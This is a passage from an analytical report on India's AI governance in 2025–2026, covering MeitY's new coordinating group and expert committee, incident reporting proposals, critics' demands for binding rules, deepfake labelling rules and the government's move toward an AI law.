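Two committee members, Ravindran and Avinash Agarwal, have argued for compulsory reporting in their own research. Agarwal, a telecom department official, wrote in a personal capacity with Manisha Nene. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper published the month before the guidelines, proposes requiring reports from developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and from organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Citizens could report voluntarily, and software would gather further cases from news articles and legal documents.

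Raju and Ravindran would put an independent ombudsman in charge, since India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents. Under their proposal, sector regulators could impose fines or shut a system down, depending on how serious the incident was. The guidelines include a similar network of databases but neither the ombudsman nor the compulsory reports. The committee cited the paper as forthcoming but did not explain why it chose a weaker system.

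Mandatory and voluntary reporting can be combined, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended for the United States. India could require reports of serious harm, punish companies that conceal it, and protect those that report promptly or voluntarily report near misses. That would keep most of the committee's incentive for honest reporting, but it would need a legal basis that the guidelines lack.

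### What MeitY set up in April 2026

MeitY created the coordinating group and the expert committee by two memoranda dated 13 April 2026. The group is called the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), and its name and membership differ from those in the guidelines. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the group India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

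The minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the AIGEG, with the junior minister Jitin Prasada as vice-chair. The other eight members, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), are:

- the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser and the chief executive of NITI Aayog;
- the top civil servants for telecoms, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY;
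- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

A minister as chair gives the group more political weight than a scientific adviser could, especially if it wants Parliament to change a law. But the minister also heads the ministry that promotes India's AI industry, which strengthens the earlier worry about the group's independence.

The absence of regulators from the AIGEG is probably more important. The committee's approach depends on bodies such as the RBI and TRAI, and the first task in the group's mandate is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators. The group can still consult regulators, but they have no formal part in its decisions. The Home Affairs and External Affairs ministries are also missing.

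Six of the group's nine tasks come almost word for word from the guidelines. The other three concern jobs and the economy. They reflect a recommendation in the government's Economic Survey for an authority that would fit the spread of AI to labour-market conditions, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. The group must prepare a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, assess the effect on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

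The sorting depends on whether data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers could adjust, so it could lead the government to hold back a use of AI that is safe but would put many people out of work. This is more cautious than anything in the third sutra, though the memorandum gives the group no power to make a private company wait.

*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports more immediate plans described by officials. They expected the group to push for a legal framework for AI companies and to concentrate funding on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

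The expert committee has six members. MeitY's top civil servant chairs it. The academics are Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three members represent industry bodies: NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India and MAIT, the hardware manufacturers' association. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives the committee only advisory tasks.

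MeitY described the members as a carefully selected group from research, industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). That covers two of the three groups that DAU and RegHorizon had asked for, but civil society has no seat. No seat is specifically for the legal or national security expertise that the drafting committee had recommended. The panel's chair is also a member of the AIGEG, so the panel is not independent of the group it advises.

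### The short-term action plan in late 2026

The committee's action plan has eleven short-term items. The new bodies exist, but as far as public sources show, much of the rest was unfinished or had produced no results by early December 2026.

| Short-term item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up the AI Governance Group | Done in April 2026, as the AIGEG |
| Set up the expert committee | Done in April 2026 |
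| Develop Indian risk frameworks | No national framework published |
| Find legal gaps and suggest amendments | Under way; MeitY's consultation paper delayed |
| Adopt voluntary frameworks | Some standards and industry guides; no compliance schedule |
| Publish a master circular on applicable law | No circular published |
| Prepare for an incident database and complaints system | Draft schema for telecoms; no national database |
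| Develop clear liability regimes | Unresolved |
| Widen access to data, computing power and models | Progress on data; little on computing power by February |
| Run awareness and training programmes | Under way |
| Put safety tools into operation | Research funded; extent of use unclear |

AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing datasets and models, had 1,500 datasets when the committee wrote and more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to MeitY. The number of models rose from 217 to 273. Computing power barely changed over the same months, remaining at just over 38,000 processors against a target of 100,000.

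The 9 to 12 months that the committee suggested for the compliance schedule ended in early November 2026. Without a schedule, companies still don't know when the government expects them to comply or when it might make any of the commitments mandatory.

Liability remains open partly because of doubts about a statute the committee relied on. In September 2026, ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* reported on a working paper in which Ravindran and three co-authors questioned whether the Consumer Protection Act can assign responsibility when AI products and services cause harm. It is easier to prove that an advertisement for an AI product was false than to decide which of several companies caused an injury, so the Act could work for false advertising but fail for injuries.

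The database is still missing, though it is not strictly late, because the plan schedules its operation for the medium term. But the government spent 2026 reconsidering whether a law was needed without the national evidence the committee had wanted it to collect.

*TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the telecom regulator, TRAI, released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom systems on 30 October 2026. The final version could fill the gap identified by Agarwal and Nene, who want mandatory reporting of high-risk AI failures in telecoms and an existing government body to manage the data. The draft is not binding, so if an operator's spam filter had cut off a rural clinic in December 2026, for example, the operator would have had no new duty to report it.

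## The case for binding rules and the government's turn towards a law

Many critics of the guidelines want enforceable duties, which TRAI's draft lacks. Some argued for them in early 2025 in comments on the January report, so the committee had their comments before it began writing. Others responded to the finished text or to the government's later interest in a law.

### Responses to the January 2025 report

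The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital rights group in New Delhi, argued that principles such as fairness often remain aspirations without a way to enforce them. It asked for legislation requiring outside audits, oversight of companies, and algorithmic impact assessments, studies of whom a system could harm and how. The requirements would vary by use, much as they do under the EU's AI Act, with strict ones for AI systems used by police and welfare agencies and few for the makers of a simple chatbot.

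The foundation objected to relying on existing law mainly because legislators had written it with human decisions in mind. A manager who turns applicants away because of their caste knows what he is doing, and a court can question him about it. Software can produce the same result without anyone intending it, by using information that correlates with caste, such as a surname or an address. The foundation calls this proxy discrimination and wanted the law to address it. It also wanted rules for the algorithms that allocate work and set pay for delivery riders and drivers.

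The Centre for Internet & Society was more concerned with regulators' capacity. It wanted the government to map the central and state rules that apply to AI and check whether the responsible bodies could enforce them. In healthcare, it had found overlapping and sometimes uncoordinated laws, guidelines and regulators. It also wanted rights and means of redress for people affected by AI, as well as responsibilities for those who build and use it. The committee partly met these requests by recommending a legal review and training for regulators. It proposed no immediate new rights, though MeitY's published text allows for them if existing rules prove inadequate.

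The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised the opposite objection. It calls AI a "marketing term" for many different uses of machine learning, some of them 30 years old. In its view, discrimination, fraud and illegal content are familiar problems of digital technology, and regulating "AI" means regulating computing in general, which puts free expression at risk. The group argues that regulators should instead consider how much damage a particular product could do. It suggests reviewing diagnostic software much as regulators review drugs, and leaving many liability disputes to contracts between buyers and sellers.

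Contracts could work well enough between a hospital and its software supplier, since each can hire lawyers and refuse bad terms, but the patient has no contract with the supplier. The argument is also weaker for AI agents than for the spam filters and translation tools on the group's list, and the committee expected agents to require some rethinking.

### Responses to the November text

The Internet Freedom Foundation's response to the guidelines appeared in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* on 27 November 2025. It welcomed the new institutions as a way to build expertise in government and thought the passage on certifying content was better than the January version, but most of its requests remained unmet. In the foundation's view, the committee had worked out its plan for industry more fully than its protection of people's rights.

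The foundation worries most about the government's own use of AI. People can stop using a shopping app, but they can't choose a different police force or ration system. The committee asks public agencies to explain their systems and handle complaints, as it asks companies to do. The foundation wanted special duties for the state, and listed what was missing:

- a public register of the algorithms used in welfare and policing;
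- a right to a human alternative for essential services;
- an ombudsman or tribunal for harm caused by algorithms.

It also pointed out that people often can't get information about public systems owned by private organisations. Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to process airline passengers, belongs to a private non-profit company and so falls outside the Right to Information Act.

Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, makes a similar argument from a case in Telangana. Samagra Vedika, a state computer system, wrongly matched a rickshaw puller with a car owner of a similar name, and the rickshaw puller's widow lost her family's subsidised rice. Thousands of other families also lost their benefits and had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. No law required officials to explain or review these decisions. Pattanaik wants an AI law that holds the state to the same standard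 as businesses, with duties that depend on risk.

The Constitution already protects people from arbitrary decisions by the state, so the widow could in principle have gone to court, but a court case costs far more than the rice. A duty to check the match before stopping the ration would have helped her much more. Her experience also raises doubts about the committee's reliance on human oversight, because officials were involved and simply accepted the system's result.

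Pattanaik also complains that MeitY makes most of the existing rules on AI under the IT Act, without a vote in Parliament. The ministry can therefore drop them as easily as it issues them. In March 2024 it told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, but abandoned the requirement about two weeks later after industry protested. Companies could reply that this was a bad rule and that a statute would have taken much longer to correct.

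Businesses had less to object to in the guidelines. The consultancy EY, in its *AI governance guidelines*, calls them pragmatic and expects the incident database and the emphasis on human accountability to improve safety without new compliance burdens. But EY thinks the guidelines' effect may depend on how soon the government sets up sandboxes and reforms copyright, and on how judges interpret the law. NASSCOM and two other industry bodies have had a more direct say since April 2026, through their seats on the expert committee.

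### A rejected job applicant

A particular case makes it easier to judge whether existing law is enough. Suppose a private logistics company in Ahmedabad uses software to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs. The software, trained on past employees' records, predicts who will stay for two years and gives low scores to people from certain postcodes, where many of the city's Muslims live. A well-qualified Muslim woman applies and gets an automatic rejection.

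The annexures to MeitY's published text suggest several statutes that might help her. The IT Act and the criminal code are of little use, because nobody has impersonated, defamed or cheated her. What other law can do depends on why the software rejected her:

| What went wrong | Law that may apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread her qualifications | DPDP Act, which requires accurate data for decisions about people | Most duties are not enforceable until May 2027 |
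| The vendor falsely advertised the software as unbiased | Consumer Protection Act | A penalty for the advertising would not reopen her application |
| The software marks women down | Code on Wages, which bars sex discrimination in recruitment | She would have to prove a pattern she cannot see |
| The software marks down postcodes where many Muslims live | No clear remedy against a private employer | The data are accurate, and nobody intended to discriminate |

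Existing law doesn't cover the case in the last row. The Constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, so she would have a claim against a government department that used the same software, but India has no general statute against religious discrimination by private employers. The DPDP Act wouldn't help her either, since her address is correct and the Act gives her no right to an explanation of an automated decision.

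The Internet Governance Project gives sex discrimination as an example of a harm that is already illegal, and notes that people could challenge an AI tool "proven" to discriminate. But discrimination is hard for a job applicant to prove. Suppose a company's hiring software shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 10 of every 100 equally qualified women. The company could find this in its records within minutes, but each rejected woman sees only her own rejection email.

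The hiring case therefore supports both sides. A human recruiter could also throw out applications from Muslim neighbourhoods, so a general equality law would deal with the missing ban on religious discrimination better than an AI law. But software can apply the same hidden rule to thousands of people, and applicants need some way to discover it. A compulsory audit would help, and the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Centre for Internet & Society had asked for audits in their comments on the January report. The committee's approach works poorly here because recruitment has no sector regulator to order an audit.

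### Labelling rules and the effect of penalties

In a survey of Indian healthcare by the Centre for Internet & Society in early 2024, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. More than a third of the technology companies did not report any such checks. The question was about privacy and security, which companies have legal and commercial reasons to check. Fewer may look for bias, because finding it could be embarrassing.

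MeitY was already consulting on binding rules for deepfakes in November 2025, the month it released the guidelines, rather than waiting to see whether voluntary measures would work. It amended the IT Rules the following February, and Pattanaik calls the result India's first binding rules specific to AI. The amendments came into force on 20 February and require platforms to detect and label "synthetically generated information" and restrict harmful material, according to IAPP. Platforms must remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it, down from 36 hours previously.

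Platforms that don't comply could lose their immunity under Section 79, which covers criminal as well as civil liability, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026). Few large platforms could safely operate without this immunity, so they have a much stronger reason to comply than they would under a voluntary code.

Platforms also have a reason to remove too much. They could end up in court for leaving up an unlawful deepfake, but deleting lawful satire will probably only annoy its author. When they have three hours to decide, deletion is the safer choice. In a statement published by NewsClick (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation warned of over-removal and argued that the rules were incompatible with the constitutional right to free speech. It repeated its concern about the three-hour limit in a report with the Center for the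 Study of Organized Hate, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026).

MeitY soon proposed further amendments, and press bodies including the Editors Guild of India demanded their "unconditional withdrawal". One later proposal would require the AI label to stay visible throughout a video. According to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*, the foundation called this ad hoc policymaking that left companies unsure what they had to do.

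The foundation campaigns for binding rules, but it opposed the labelling rules because they mainly give officials more power over platforms, while it wants enforceable rights for citizens and limits on the state. The labelling rules show that penalties can make companies overcorrect when only one kind of mistake is punished. A duty to audit hiring software and disclose the results would carry less of that risk. The labelling rules have not ended the problem either. Eight months after they took effect, the minister was still warning that deepfakes were getting better and harder to recognise.

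### Whether rules should wait for evidence

The Centre for Internet & Society objected that an incident database records harm only after it has happened. It wanted organisations to assess risks before deploying a system, and the government to start its database with risks researchers had already identified. Access Now, an international digital rights group, likewise called for a "proactive approach" in its *Comments on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report* (2025). The Internet Freedom Foundation feared that people who depend on the state for essential services would in effect become test subjects.

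The foundation overstates how long the guidelines would make regulators wait. It says the Indian approach deals with harms once they are "real and specific", but that wording dates from the January report. The November committee also prioritises threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and a threat can exist before anyone is hurt. The guidelines therefore allow regulators to act early but do not require them to.

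There is a good argument for waiting, because rules written too early can easily address the wrong problems. A law drafted around the chatbots of 2023 would probably have been of little use for governing agents. The Internet Governance Project sees little value in general principles without evidence about each application's distinct problems.

But waiting makes sense only if the evidence will emerge. The victim of a deepfake usually finds out and complains, so officials can learn about the problem without searching for it. The rejected applicant in Ahmedabad doesn't know that her postcode counted against her, so she will never report it to a database. Somebody needs a duty to look for hidden harms like hers. The government could require tests and records for high-risk systems now and decide about bans or licences once it has the results. This would cost employers something, and some small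 ones might go back to reading applications by hand.

### The government's change of position in 2026

At the launch of the guidelines, MeitY's S. Krishnan said that India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation", according to the film-industry site Creative First. Within six months, officials began to describe a different plan. They expected the AIGEG to push for a legal framework in April 2026 that would cover every company offering AI tools in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots, according to Aryan. One official said that AI raised different challenges from those covered by the existing rules for internet companies, and that its developers "must be held accountable". The officials were anonymous and the government had announced nothing, so this was at most an early sign of a change in policy.

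Krishnan said much the same in public on 3 July, at an industry event on cybersecurity. He thought existing law had been adequate for India's initial concerns, such as deepfakes, because the government could make new rules under it. But as threats evolved with the technology, he said, "We may need to make a new law." Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports that he gave no timetable. Krishnan presented this as consistent with his earlier position, saying that he and the minister had always said they would consider regulation when the time was right.

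On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month as a basis for future regulation. Safety would be its most important subject, he said, and it would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, harm to users and training for workers, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He had not given up the committee's methods, though. He said that law alone could not regulate AI, that India needed techno-legal solutions, and that industry had to take "the primary responsibility".

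On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He now expected the consultation paper in the "coming weeks". He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also wanted the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain what had changed since December 2025, when the government told Parliament that a single cross-sector law was unnecessary at that stage.

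The month ended on 8 November without a consultation paper on a law. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern over AI and encryption. Krishnan had also cited the technology's progress in July, as a reason to consider a law.

There is no good evidence that the critics changed the government's mind. Neither Krishnan nor Vaishnaw credited them in these reports, and the reasons they gave were mostly cybersecurity, deepfakes and the pace of the technology. Vaishnaw wanted to make sure no section of society was left behind, which comes closest to the critics' concerns about exclusion. But the published accounts of his plans mention no right to an explanation, ban on proxy discrimination or special duties for the state. On 8 October, he discussed the government's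 own use of AI in terms of how departments would buy it.
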